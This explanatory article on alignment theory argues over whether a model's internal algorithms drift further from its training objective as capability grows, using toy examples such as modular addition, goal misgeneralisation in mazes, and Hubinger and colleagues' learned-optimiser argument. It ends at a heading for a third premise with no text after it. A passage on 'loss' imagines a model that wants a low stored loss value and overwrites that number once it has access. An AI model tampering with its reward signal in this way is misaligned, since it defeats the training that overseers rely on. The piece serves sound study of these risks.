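# Why the gap between a training objective and a model's internal algorithms is expected to widen as models grow more capable

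## What a training objective fixes and what it leaves open

A training objective is the quantity that training raises or lowers, such as prediction error or the reward for an answer. Developers choose the objective and can usually write it on one line, but they don't write the procedure the trained model uses to do well on it. Training produces that procedure by adjusting the numbers inside the model. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, argue that the objective becomes a poorer guide to the procedure as models grow more capable, which makes their behaviour harder to predict. Judging this argument requires a fairly exact understanding of what an objective does to a network, which a very small network is enough to show.

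### Training by small corrections

A neural network turns input numbers into output numbers by combining them, layer after layer, with stored numbers called parameters, or weights. These start out random, so the network's first answers are worthless. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, describes the training that follows as a cycle of guessing, checking and updating.

A network can be trained solely to add two numbers on a clock with 113 hours. On this clock 32 + 41 is 73, but 100 + 50 is 37, because 150 is 37 more than 113. The network receives a pair of numbers and returns a probability for each of the 113 possible answers. *Deep learning as program synthesis* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the history of this example, now a standard one among people who study the insides of networks. There are 12,769 possible pairs. The developers train the network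 on perhaps 30% of them and hold back the rest as a test.

Checking requires a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on the objective; lower is better. Here the loss for one pair is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer. Updating is the work of gradient descent. For every weight, the computer works out how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. This rate of change is the weight's gradient. Each weight then moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

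new weight = old weight − (step size × gradient)

If a weight's gradient is −0.3 and the step size is 0.01, the weight goes up by 0.003. Training repeats this process many thousands of times, each time with the next batch of pairs.

Neural networks are trained with backpropagation, which computes the gradient for every weight in one forward pass and one backward pass. Steven Byrnes, in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* (2021), calculates that getting the same information by nudging each weight and rerunning the network would take 1,000,001 runs for a million weights. The gradients give a direction in which to adjust each weight, but they don't describe what the weights compute together. Byrnes remarks that in a network 200 layers deep, nobody knows what calculation is going on in layer 100.

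### Predicting words and frames

Language models learn from the same kind of loss. The text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Next-token prediction scores it on the one that really came next. For a text with N predicted tokens the loss is

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(true next token | all tokens before it)

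Sebastian Raschka, who writes teaching material on language models, gives two reference values: a probability of 0.5 on the true token costs 0.693, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.605. Confident mistakes are expensive. With invented probabilities, and each word counted as one token, the nursery-rhyme line "Mary had a little lamb" comes out like this:

| Text so far | True next word | Probability given | Cost (−log p) |
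|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | had | 0.10 | 2.303 |
| Mary had | a | 0.40 | 0.916 |
| Mary had a | little | 0.05 | 2.996 |
| Mary had a little | lamb | 0.90 | 0.105 |

The four losses add up to 6.320, so the average loss is 1.58. If an update raises the probability of "little" from 0.05 to 0.20, the average drops to 1.23. The model might assign the higher probability because it has stored the rhyme, or because it has learned that small animals often follow "had a". The loss depends only on the four probabilities, so it falls by the same amount in either case.

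Next-frame prediction applies the idea to video. Slack, Hudson and colleagues (2025), in *Video Prediction of Dynamic Physical Simulations with Pixel-Space Spatiotemporal Transformers*, write the objective as a sum over time steps. At each step, the model receives frames 1 to t and predicts frame t + 1, and the loss depends on how far the prediction is from the true frame. Other developers use the text objective itself for video. *Emu3.5* (2025), the report on a model of that name from the Chinese institute BAAI, describes converting images into tokens from a visual vocabulary of 131,072 entries. The model then trains on video frames and transcripts with the ordinary next-token loss, at half weight for the visual tokens.

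Li, Jin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning from Next-Frame Prediction* that a video model can also score well without any useful representation of what the scene contains. In a fixed scene, most of the picture hardly changes, so the model can copy most of the previous frame. They address this by hiding parts of the earlier frames. They also note that direct regression, in which the model makes a single guess at the pixels, tends to produce blurred averages. For example, if a ball may bounce left or right, the guess with the lowest expected squared error shows a faint ball in both places, which never occurs in the data.

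### A sequence of objectives

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, teaches a model to predict existing data. The result is a base model, which continues text. It does not reliably follow instructions, as CSET explains, and it reproduces the unpleasant parts of the internet along with the rest. Post-training makes it usable, and the models in general use in 2026 have gone through both stages.

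Post-training usually has several stages, each with a different objective. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines three common ones. Supervised fine-tuning keeps the next-token loss but changes the data to pairs of prompts and good responses. Raschka notes that many recipes count only the response tokens towards the loss. Preference optimisation uses pairs of responses, one marked as better, and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model produces its own answers and a fixed rule checks them. For the adding network, such a rule would give a reward of 1 for the answer 73 and 0 for anything else, however the network computed it.

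According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), the Allen Institute for AI's open Olmo 3 models share a base that goes through pretraining, a further "mid-training" stage, an extension to longer texts, and fine-tuning on worked-out reasoning. The conversational and reasoning variants then both go through preference optimisation and training with verifiable rewards, but the conversational variant gets more fine-tuning first. The order of stages varies between models. Among the six open models that *Represented but misread* (2026) compares before and after post-training, Apertus 1.5 went through reinforcement learning before preference optimisation, while OLMo 2 went through it after. Emu3.5 started from the weights of Qwen3, an existing language model, so part of its history of objectives comes from another developer's training run.

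So "the objective" of a current model refers to several objectives, which training applies one after another to the same weights. Each starts from the internal algorithms that the earlier ones left.

### Objective, function, algorithm, goal

Discussions of what a model "was trained to do" tend to run together four things that the adding network keeps apart.

The adding network's *objective* is the average loss over the training pairs. The *function* it has learned is the full mapping from inputs to outputs, which includes the probabilities it returns for all 12,769 pairs, even those it wasn't trained on. The objective constrains this function only on the training pairs. A network can get all of those right and do no better than chance on the others, as the adding network does during an early phase of training.

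The *algorithm* is the procedure by which the network gets from input to output. Early in training, the network seems to store the sums it has seen in something like a lookup table. Much later, a different procedure takes over, in which the network represents each number as a position on a circle and adds two numbers by adding their angles. For every candidate answer c, it then computes cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) at several frequencies k. These cosines all equal 1 and add up when c is the right answer, but largely cancel when it is wrong. The training data contained facts such as "32 and 41 gives 73" but no trigonometry.

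Knowing the function completely would still not be enough to identify the algorithm. A lookup table with all 12,769 entries and the trigonometric method give the same output for every input. They differ in their internal computations, and further training would probably change them in different ways.

A *learned goal* is what a trained model's behaviour is directed at. Many networks have none; the adding network, for example, only computes a sum. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well by a criterion represented inside it. By that definition, whether a network is an optimiser depends on its algorithm, so good results alone do not show that it is one. The paper gives the example of a bottle cap, which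 keeps water in the bottle very well without doing any search.

Where a network does pursue a goal, that goal can differ from the training objective. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent would earn the same reward there whether its goal was to reach a door or to reach something red, but in a maze with blue doors and red furniture, the two goals would lead it to different places. The blue-door maze is off-distribution, meaning that it lies outside the training distribution, the range of inputs that a model meets in training. The same ambiguity can arise in addition. If the developers had used only numbers up to 56, no total would have reached 113, and a network that wraps around at 113 would have had the same loss as one that outputs 112 for every larger total.

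### How a score on outputs shapes the inside

The prediction losses above compare an output with the true answer and contain no term for how the model produced that output. They still shape the algorithm, because the gradient passes back through every internal step that contributed to the output. But this influence is indirect, and training can produce internal structures that the objective gives no obvious reason to expect.

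Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, identified three ways that training can produce internal features in transformers, the network design behind most language models. First, a feature can lower the loss by improving the prediction of the very next token. Second, it can help predict a much later token, because the computation at each token can draw on internal results from earlier ones. Training on the later token's loss then also adjusts the computation at the earlier position. Third, the same weights operate at every position, so a computation that is useful at one position also runs at positions where it is not.

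One of their test tasks begins with a run of random tokens and continues with whichever token was most frequent among them. During the random part, tracking the most frequent token so far cannot improve the next guess, but the trained networks tracked it anyway. When the researchers blocked the two indirect routes during training, the trace of that token became much weaker. In a harder variant, blocking the corrections from later positions stopped the networks from learning the task. So training these networks only to predict the next token did not limit them to computations useful for that prediction. These are two-layer networks on toy problems, but the routes exist in any transformer with this structure.

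The training objective still affects a model's internal representations. *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) compared small language networks that had identical designs but different objectives. One network learned to predict tokens and another learned from correctness feedback, and their internal representations differed greatly, with a correlation of about 0.08 between matching layers. The supervision differed along with the objective, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the objective's formula. It does show that a network's design alone does not determine its internal representations.

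Inductive bias is whatever makes training favour one solution over others that fit the data equally well. The adding network's loss was already close to its minimum while the network was still memorising, so a better fit can hardly explain its later move to trigonometry. *Deep learning as program synthesis* suggests a preference for simpler procedures, but says this may not be the right description. The post also mentions heavy regularisation in the original experiments, which typically means steadily pulling all weights towards zero. That pull acts on the weights directly rather than through the outputs, so it is an exception to the rule that training only scores answers. However, it only favours small weights, and researchers had to investigate separately to find that small weights here meant a method based on circles and cosines.

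Investigations of this kind rely on two basic tools, probes and ablations. A probe is a simple test of whether some quantity can be read off a network's internal activity. Rofin and colleagues used probes to look for the leading token. A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the network uses it. An ablation removes part of the network's activity, and if this ruins the answers, that is evidence that the network uses what was removed. In the adding network, ablations confirmed the parts of the trigonometric procedure one by one. Nobody has a comparable account of next-word prediction, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that even writing down a candidate algorithm from start to finish is difficult.

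Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known pessimists about advanced AI, build on this contrast in *Why does gradient descent matter?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that the readable code engineers write is the machinery for adjusting the numbers, and that the AI is the numbers. That description is correct, but it applies to the adding network as much as to the largest language model, and researchers did eventually work out the adding network. This technology always leaves some gap between objective and algorithm, and the dispute is over whether that gap widens. "Gap" can mean at least four things, but the basic claim is that as models become more capable, knowing what they were trained on reveals less about the algorithms inside them, and therefore less about what they will do in situations that training did not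 cover.

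## What "gap" and "widening" can mean

Partway through training, the adding network switched from stored sums to trigonometry. This widened the gap between objective and algorithm if "gap" means how little the two resemble each other, since cosines have less to do with "give the right sum" than a list of sums does. But the gap closed if it means how hard it is to predict the network's answers from the objective, because the network now gets every pair right. Arguments about capable models often mix such meanings, so it helps to distinguish four: the description gap, underdetermination, goal mismatch and the prediction shortfall.

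### Four gaps and how to measure them

The description gap is large when an accurate account of the learned algorithm hardly mentions the objective. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to locate this gap, using three levels that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed for studying information processing. The computational level covers the problem a system solves, which the paper takes from the training objective for a language model. The algorithmic level covers the representations and procedures that approximate a solution. The implementation level covers the parts that carry out those procedures, which in a language model are weights and units. The description gap lies between the computational and algorithmic levels. It has no standard measure, but a usable one is extra description length, meaning how much more an engineer who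 already knows the objective would need to be told to rebuild the algorithm. For the adding network, that is roughly a paragraph about angles and frequencies.

Underdetermination is the fact that several different algorithms can reach the same loss. To measure it, fix a small margin ε and collect every model f whose loss L is within that margin of the best:

R(ε) = { f : L(f) ≤ L(best) + ε }

This collection is known as the Rashomon set. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) measures disagreement within it by "ambiguity", the share of inputs on which at least two members give different answers. For the question here, those inputs should be off-distribution. Counting the members doesn't measure disagreement. When Apicella and colleagues trained pools of 100 networks, varying only the starting weights often produced fewer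 near-best networks than varying only the order of the data, but those networks disagreed more.

Goal mismatch is the distance between a learned goal and the objective. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, use the example of a simulated mouse that earns reward for reaching cheese, in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. As with the red doors, only mazes that separate the two possible goals, the cheese and the corner, reveal the mismatch. Its size there is the regret, the reward that the mouse misses by not behaving optimally:

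regret = best achievable reward − reward achieved

This measure makes sense only if the system has a goal. That is too easy to assume, because any behaviour maximises some made-up goal that rewards exactly that behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes a formal measure that avoids this problem by allowing only goals about states of the world, not about the system's own actions.

The prediction shortfall is how badly an observer who knows only the objective forecasts behaviour. If the observer gives a probability p to each of N possible behaviours, and y is 1 when the behaviour occurs and 0 when it doesn't, the Brier score is

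B = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses this score to grade forecasts of whether further training will make a model misbehave. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) instead correlates the forecast changes in a model's traits with the measured changes.

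The shortfall depends on what the observer knows, so a definition has to specify that knowledge. Chen and colleagues train their models on 32 datasets, all by supervised fine-tuning. An observer who knew only the loss formula would have to make the same forecast for a model fine-tuned on astronomy questions as for one fine-tuned on answers written to instil a flaw. The shortfall is therefore nearly always larger for that observer than for one who has also read the training data.

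### How a gap can grow while the loss falls

On the training distribution itself, there is a limit to how far the prediction shortfall can grow. The expected loss of a next-token predictor splits into two parts:

expected loss = H + average KL(true probabilities ‖ model's probabilities)

H is the unpredictability of the text, which training cannot reduce. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, so any fall in the expected loss brings them closer. A forecast that the model will give each token about its true probability therefore becomes more accurate as the model improves. For a pure next-token predictor on familiar text, this gap must narrow as capability grows, so a claim that it widens has to be about unfamiliar inputs.

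The gap can widen on inputs outside the training range. Suppose again that the adding network trains only on numbers up to 56. Before training, an observer can predict fairly well that the network will respond to 100 + 50 by giving all 113 answers roughly equal probability. After training, the loss is near zero, but the observer cannot tell whether the network will wrap around to 37 or stop at 112. Training has made the network competent, but it has also made the objective a worse guide to what the network does with large numbers.

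Underdetermination can also grow during successful training. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) used the average KL divergence between models' predictions to compare small language models that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. By step 256, the models had all learned to match overall word frequencies, and their predictions were very similar. Between steps 256 and 2,000, each model began to use context in its own way, and their predictions diverged sharply even as the loss kept falling.

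After step 2,000, the models slowly became more alike again. The larger ones did so faster, while the smallest finished about as far apart as they had started. A claim that the gap widens therefore needs to specify whether it widens over training time or with model size. Here, the gap widened and then narrowed over training, and the late narrowing was faster in the larger models. However, those models had only 410 million parameters, and the test text resembled the training text, so the result is weak evidence about unfamiliar inputs.

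Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that goal mismatch can survive near-perfect training. Suppose that the best possible reward is 1 and that the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes. A mouse that always heads for the corner then loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum can leave its behavior unchanged. If the cheese is away from the corner in 95% of later mazes, and the mouse loses more than 0.8 in each of those, it will lose more than 0.76 on average. The theorem shows that this can happen, but not how likely it is. They also prove that the mismatch cannot survive near-perfect training with the same reward for cheese if an adversary keeps choosing the mazes where the mouse does worst.

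### Four hard cases

Simple systems are a good test of these definitions, because for them the answers are not in doubt.

| System | Description gap | Do equally good rivals behave differently? | Goal mismatch | Prediction shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table of the training sums | Small | Yes, on every missing pair | No goal | None on stored pairs, near total elsewhere |
| Perfect tic-tac-toe player | Depends on the method | In moves, not in results | Possible, but invisible in the results | None for results, some for moves |
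| Network that adds correctly | Large | No | No goal | None |
| Model that asks what the next token will be | Looks small | Yes, on unfamiliar inputs | Probably small | Can be large |

The lookup table shows most clearly the risk of treating a short description as a sign of safety. Its whole algorithm is "store the training answers", which is about as close to the objective as an algorithm can get. But with 30% of the pairs stored, about 8,900 are missing. The table could contain anything for those pairs without changing its training loss, and an observer who expects correct sums there will nearly always be wrong. The network that adds correctly uses a strange method, but its answers are what an observer would expect. It accepts only the numbers from 0 to 112, so any other correct algorithm would give the same answers on every input.

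We can predict that a perfect tic-tac-toe player never loses, and that two perfect players always draw, without knowing how the players work. A perfect player might search every continuation for the best guaranteed result, in which case the objective is central to its algorithm. Or it might follow a list of rules about corners and blocked lines that need not refer to winning. The objective doesn't determine every move, since all nine opening squares lead to a draw with perfect play, and a player that prefers the slowest available win would have just as good a record. This case counts against any simple version of the widening claim, because at the limit of ability the results follow from the objective, whatever the algorithm.

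The trickiest case is the imagined model whose internal procedure contains the explicit question "what will the next token be?" An account of this model would mention the objective constantly, but the question only restates the task, so an engineer would still need an explanation of how the model produces its answer. Extra description length is therefore a better measure of the description gap than how often the account mentions the objective, which would give this model almost no gap. The question also doesn't determine how the model behaves outside training. In training there is always a true next token, but when the model writes new text, the next token is whatever it outputs. One version of the model might answer with what a typical web page would contain, and another with whatever it is about to output, which would make every answer correct. Both versions could have had the same loss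 in training.

### "Just next-token predictors"

In 2025 Tyler Austin Harper wrote in *The Atlantic* that language models don't think and instead make statistical guesses about which word comes next. Kelsey Piper replied in *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), published in the magazine The Argument. Piper asked the base version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, who was president in 1880, and it continued the phrase with invented history. Current assistants, which have gone through post-training, answer the question. Because they can also produce deliberately improbable text on request, Piper treats next-token prediction as a capacity a model has rather than as what the model is.

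A reader objected under the article that post-training only shifts the predictions, and that almost all the information in a model comes from the base model. Piper holds that almost all the intelligent behaviour comes from post-training. Neither offers a measurement, and they disagree partly about what "next-token predictor" means. The phrase can describe how developers trained a model, the form of its output (a probability for every token), or the algorithm that produces that output. The reader is right that post-training does not change the form of the output, but little follows from this about what a model can do. As *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) points out, a model that runs in a loop with software tools can carry out a whole course of action through next-token outputs, since each result is fed back to it as text.

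In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander (2026), who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, responds to the harder version of the objection, that a model is still a predictor underneath even after post-training. He says this confuses levels. Evolution optimised the human genome for survival and reproduction, but a genome is too small to hold everything a person needs to know, so evolution produced brains that learn. According to the theory of predictive coding, brains learn largely by predicting their next sensory input and correcting their errors. This learning builds the models of the world that people think with. In the analogy to AI, companies correspond to evolution, next-token prediction to sensory prediction, and whatever training has built inside the network to thought.

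A person doing a sum does not think about reproduction or about predicting the teacher's next word, even if both help to explain why people can do sums. Alexander's example for a language model is Anthropic's research on how its model Claude predicts line breaks, which is a next-token task. Nobody would have guessed from the objective that Claude tracks its position in the line along a helix in a six-dimensional space and compares lengths by rotating such shapes.

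These examples establish a description gap, and the line-break case does so with evidence from inside a real model. The comparison with evolution is looser. Alexander admits that it is slightly off, because evolution corresponds to the companies and not to next-token prediction, and calls the match between the two kinds of prediction close but inexact. Alexander's best example of goal mismatch is a monk who takes a vow of celibacy, using a brain that evolution optimised for reproduction, in circumstances far from those that shaped it. Most people's behaviour fits the evolutionary account better. For example, an observer who knew only about reproduction would correctly predict that parents feed their children. So even in humans, where the description gap is wide, an observer who knows the objective can predict a fair amount of behaviour. The comparison gives no reason to think that the gap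 or the success of these predictions changes steadily with intelligence.

*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) argues that a product gains a new function when its makers rework it for a new use. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy after children started playing with it and its makers added colours and moulds. WD-40 was designed to displace water and also works as a lubricant, but its makers seem never to have reworked the basic formula for that purpose, so the paper still classes it as a water displacer. Developers do rework language models to answer questions and give advice, so the paper groups them with Play-Doh. The argument is persuasive for assistants but does not apply to base models, which have not been reworked in this way. It shows that a list of a model's objectives should include the later ones.

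Their other argument bears more directly on prediction. If one language model is trained to answer questions about baseball and another to give baking advice, next-token prediction cannot explain why only the first knows who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s. They compare the "just next token" view with the gene's-eye view of evolution, which treats genes as the only units that selection works on. Organisms do copy genes, but a biologist who looked only at competition between genes would miss how they work together in a genome. Similarly, a model produces text token by token, but describing that process leaves out the network of associations that makes the result a sensible paragraph. The baseball example does show that the next-token formula alone cannot explain the difference between the two models, though an observer who also knew the training data could easily explain it.

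### What the objective does explain

There is a good case that the training objective helps explain a network's internal algorithms. Ku and colleagues compare the objective to aerodynamics, which tells a biologist a great deal about wings before any dissection. Training keeps the computations that lowered the loss, so nearly every part of a network should be there for a reason that involves prediction. Alexander concedes a similar point about people, that every human faculty can be explained by its effects on survival and reproduction. The equivalent claim about networks is slightly too strong, because the features Rofin and colleagues studied also run at positions where they are useless, although they exist because they are useful elsewhere.

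The objective also requires more than its short definition suggests. To predict the token after "2 + 2 =", a model has to get the sum right. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) proves that minimising the next-token loss yields text that no test program up to a given size can distinguish from the training text, even when it examines many tokens at a time. This is because any program that could tell them apart would also provide a way to reduce the loss further. We therefore should not expect a model to write incoherent paragraphs just because it was trained to predict one token at a time.

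Explaining why a part exists is much easier than predicting which parts will exist. Aerodynamics explains both flapping and soaring, but it doesn't predict which a particular bird will do. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) argues that "it was trained to predict the next token" fits any output after the fact but predicts none in advance. One reply is that it does predict that models will fail when a familiar puzzle changes slightly. The paper answers that this prediction depends on a further assumption that the model matches surface patterns, and that the training objective is equally compatible with a general skill.

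Still, the objective can be used to forecast some behaviour, so "nothing" is too strong. Ku and colleagues report that researchers predicted from the objective that GPT-4 would count letters more accurately when the answer was a number that is common in text, and then found that it was far more accurate in those cases. The objective also explains well why a model's parts are present. How much behaviour it can forecast is an empirical question.

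### Four uses of "loss"

Sentences such as "the model minimises its loss" add to the confusion, and alignment researchers have distinguished four meanings of "loss" in them. It can be the number a computer calculates during training and uses to correct the weights, or the mathematical function that theorems are about. It can also stand in for what the developers want, as when someone calls a loss function "aligned" with the goal of writing good novels. Finally, it can be something the model itself tries to reduce.

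Only the calculated number changes the weights. Talk of an aligned loss function is the least helpful of the four, because a formula that scores outputs does not contain a goal. It is clearer to say what the model should do and why training with that formula would produce a model that does it.

The claim that a model tries to reduce its loss is a claim about a learned goal, and low loss is not evidence for it. The claim is also ambiguous, because the model's goal could be to predict future text as accurately as possible or to keep a low value in the part of the computer's memory that holds the loss. If the model had no access to that memory during training, it could get identical scores with either goal. If a model with the second goal later gained access, it could overwrite the number without improving its predictions.

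## The argument, premise by premise

The case for a gap that widens with capability has five steps:

1. Reaching a lower loss on rich data requires a model of whatever produced the data.
2. Diverse tasks and limited capacity favour general procedures over stored answers.
3. General procedures contain parts that the objective never mentions.
4. Greater capacity brings more algorithms within reach of training.
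5. So the objective becomes a poorer guide to behaviour in new situations.

Hubinger and colleagues supplied much of the reasoning about general procedures and capacity. They asked the narrower question of when training would produce a learned optimiser, meaning an algorithm that itself searches for good actions or answers. Most of the argument applies equally to a learned algorithm without a goal, such as the adding network's trigonometry.

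### 1. Lower loss requires a model of what produced the data

In a film of a rock falling towards the ground, a network can predict the next frame fairly well by moving the rock down about as far as it moved last time. This method fails for a frame several seconds later, because the predicted rock passes through the ground. To do better, the network needs something equivalent to the knowledge that the ground stops rocks. If someone in the film says they are about to sit down, predicting what follows well requires some knowledge of English and of chairs. Learning simple regularities reduces the loss first, and the remaining errors depend more and more on what the film is about.

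Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that the task of predicting human writing does not limit a model to the writers' abilities. One of his examples is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. Someone can write the line "8,633, 89, 97" by multiplying 89 by 97, but a predictor has to factor 8,633 because the product comes first. Suppose that the list uses only two-digit primes, with the smaller one first, and that each number is one token. There are 21 such primes, so a predictor that guesses evenly among them has a loss of −log(1/21) = 3.04 on the first factor, while a predictor that can factor the product has a loss near zero. Training to reduce the loss therefore rewards the ability to factor, which the writer of the list did not need.

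Some ordinary text has the same property. Researchers writing a scientific paper know their result because they ran the experiment, while the predictor has to anticipate it. Predicting a particular mistake also takes knowledge of the person, who can make it without trying.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), similarly describes modern AI techniques as mostly harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large body of data. A compressor and a predictor are equivalent here because a token to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to store, which is its next-token loss in bits. Anything the model learns about the subject of a text can therefore shorten the compressed file.

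In a comment under Yudkowsky's post, the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit argued that knowing what would lower the loss is very little help in predicting what a system will learn. Human brains also work partly by reducing prediction error, but people who try to predict lottery numbers don't succeed. Brains and networks both have limited resources. Kulveit expects a network to copy the process behind a person's systematic errors where that is the simplest way to predict them, and to use few resources on the random ones.

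Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, gave the example of a rock-paper-scissors game in which each player sees an encrypted version of the opponent's move in advance. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, which in some sense makes the game harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. But a player can win a third of the time without knowing anything about codes. We therefore can't use the difficulty of perfect performance to draw conclusions about a model that is far from achieving it.

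These objections show that "requires" is too strong, but a weaker premise survives them. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *GPTs are predictors not imitators*, one defender replies that the argument depends only on which way the loss gradient points for a model about as capable as a person. Yudkowsky adds that the post was meant to rebut the idea of a human ceiling, and does not compare the difficulty of the two tasks at their limits. So training *rewards* modelling the source of the data wherever simpler regularities no longer lower the loss and the network can represent something better. Experiments would have to show whether networks trained on video learn physics this way.

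Christiano's other comment, which matters more for the gap, is that the loss does not determine whether a model does its most useful thinking *in order to* predict what a person would write, or *by* predicting what a person would write. He proposes asking a model to forecast the outcome of a news story directly, then asking it to predict a person's step-by-step reasoning about the same story. If the written reasoning gives better forecasts, some of the model's ability comes from copying steps that people take, and those steps work for the model for the same reason they work for people. In 2023 he thought each method was better in some respects. He agreed with Yudkowsky that a good enough predictor would eventually have little use for human steps, but expected AI to transform the world well before that point.

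The more a model has copied human methods, the more an observer can use knowledge of people to predict its behaviour. Yudkowsky argues that because the task is difficult, models would probably not think as humans do. This doesn't follow, because, as Kulveit notes, limited resources can push a network either towards human methods or away from them.

A predictor may also have abilities that it does not normally display. One commenter imagined a model trained only on human chess games. It would need a brilliant understanding of chess to predict Magnus Carlsen's moves, but it would play like Carlsen and lose badly to a specialised chess program. Another commenter replied that if the game records named the winner before the moves, a user could ask for a game that White wins and get much stronger play. An observer who knew the objective would correctly expect human-looking chess by default, but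 how strong the play becomes under the unusual request depends on what the model has learned.

### 2. Diverse tasks and limited capacity favour general procedures

Storing every answer can take much more space than storing the rule that generates them. A complete table for the adding network has 12,769 entries of log₂ 113 ≈ 6.8 bits each, or about 87,000 bits in total, while the rule that generates them fits in one line.

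Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the same pressure with a single long maze. A method for finding a path through any maze is fairly short, and shorter than a list of every turn through this one, so a training process that strongly favours short descriptions might produce a general maze solver after seeing only one maze. Compression helps only where there is a general pattern to find, so a classifier trained on random noise would gain nothing from it.

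They also built a toy model to show why diversity might favour search in particular. It measures optimisation power in bits, where each bit halves the set of candidate policies, or ways of behaving. Ten bits are enough to pick out one policy from 1,024. The model has four quantities:

- P is the total optimisation power of the training process.
- N is the number of distinct situations, each of which needs its own policy.
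- x is the number of bits of search that the learned algorithm does for itself in each situation, at run time.
- f(x) is what training has to spend to produce an algorithm capable of that much search.

Training spends f(x) on the ability to search and divides the remaining P − f(x) among the N situations as ready-made tuning. Search happens afresh in each situation, so all x bits count every time. The best amount of search is therefore

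x* = the x that maximises (P − f(x))/N + x, provided that f(x) ≤ P

To find it, set the derivative with respect to x to zero:

1 − f′(x)/N = 0, so f′(x*) = N

One more bit of search adds a full bit of optimization in every situation. It requires f′(x) bits of training that would otherwise be divided among N situations, so search becomes more advantageous as N grows.

If P = 1,000 and f(x) = 10x², then f′(x) = 20x and x* = N/20. The budget requires 10x² ≤ 1,000, so x cannot exceed 10.

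| Situations (N) | Search at run time (x*) | Training spent on search | Tuning per situation | Total per situation | Total with no search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 99.75 | 100.25 | 100 |
| 100 | 5 | 250 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 200 | 10 | 1,000 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 0 | 10 | 1 |

With 10 situations, search adds a quarter of a bit to a total of about 100 bits. With 200 situations, the best plan is to put all the effort into learning to search and none into preparing in advance.

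Below the cap, P has no effect on x*. If P doubles to 2,000 while N stays at 100, the algorithm still does 5 bits of search, but the tuning rises from 7.5 bits to 17.5, so search falls from 40% of the total to 22%. In this model, more training on the same range of tasks therefore makes the learned algorithm rely less on search, and only a wider range of tasks makes it rely on search more. Either change can make a model more capable, and the widening claim covers both.

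The choice of f also favours search, because 10x² is close to zero when x is small. Suppose that any search at all uses a further 100 bits, however small x is. The best total with search is then 900/N + N/40, compared with 1,000/N without it, so search raises the total only when N is above about 63. At that point x* jumps from zero to about 3.

There is good reason to expect such a threshold, because gradient descent improves a network in small steps and half of a search procedure may be useless. Hubinger and colleagues call this the problem of reachability. Training can find an algorithm only if performance rises along nearly all of some path to it, so it may never find an excellent algorithm that is surrounded by bad ones.

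The assumption that most weakens the argument is that every situation needs a completely distinct policy. If 200 situations fall into 10 families and one policy serves each family, N is effectively 10, and the best amount of search drops from 10 bits to 0.5. The adding network is an extreme case. One rule covers all 12,769 pairs, so its general procedure involves no search. The argument also treats f(x) as independent of N, on the grounds that optimisation looks much the same in any environment, which means assuming that situations share a method for finding answers even though they share no answers.

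Chess fits this description fairly well, since each new position needs its own move, but searching through possible continuations helps in nearly all of them. Much of language probably does not fit, because grammar and common facts carry over from one text to the next. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model and admit that N is vague, since one can divide the same environment into a few situations or many.

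Search also takes time whenever the model runs, so a training process that penalises slow answers favours rules of thumb worked out in advance. The 2019 paper therefore predicts that penalties on description length will encourage learned optimisers and penalties on running time will discourage them. It also speculatively conjectures that, among Boolean circuits (fixed arrangements of simple logic gates), neither the shallowest nor the smallest one that solves a problem can be an optimiser. Language models have a built-in limit on computation per token, because each token passes through a fixed number of layers.

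Running time limits an algorithm less if it can save intermediate results, because it then has longer to finish. Current reasoning models write out their intermediate steps and read them back, so running time probably restricts search less now than it did in the systems of 2019. Developers can reduce the need for learned search by supplying the search themselves, as the designers of chess and Go programs did, or by training separate systems on narrow tasks.

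The premise still holds in its general form. Diversity favours procedures that cover many cases over answers that cover one. The toy model's argument applies only to search, which is one such procedure.

### 3. General procedures contain parts the objective never mentions

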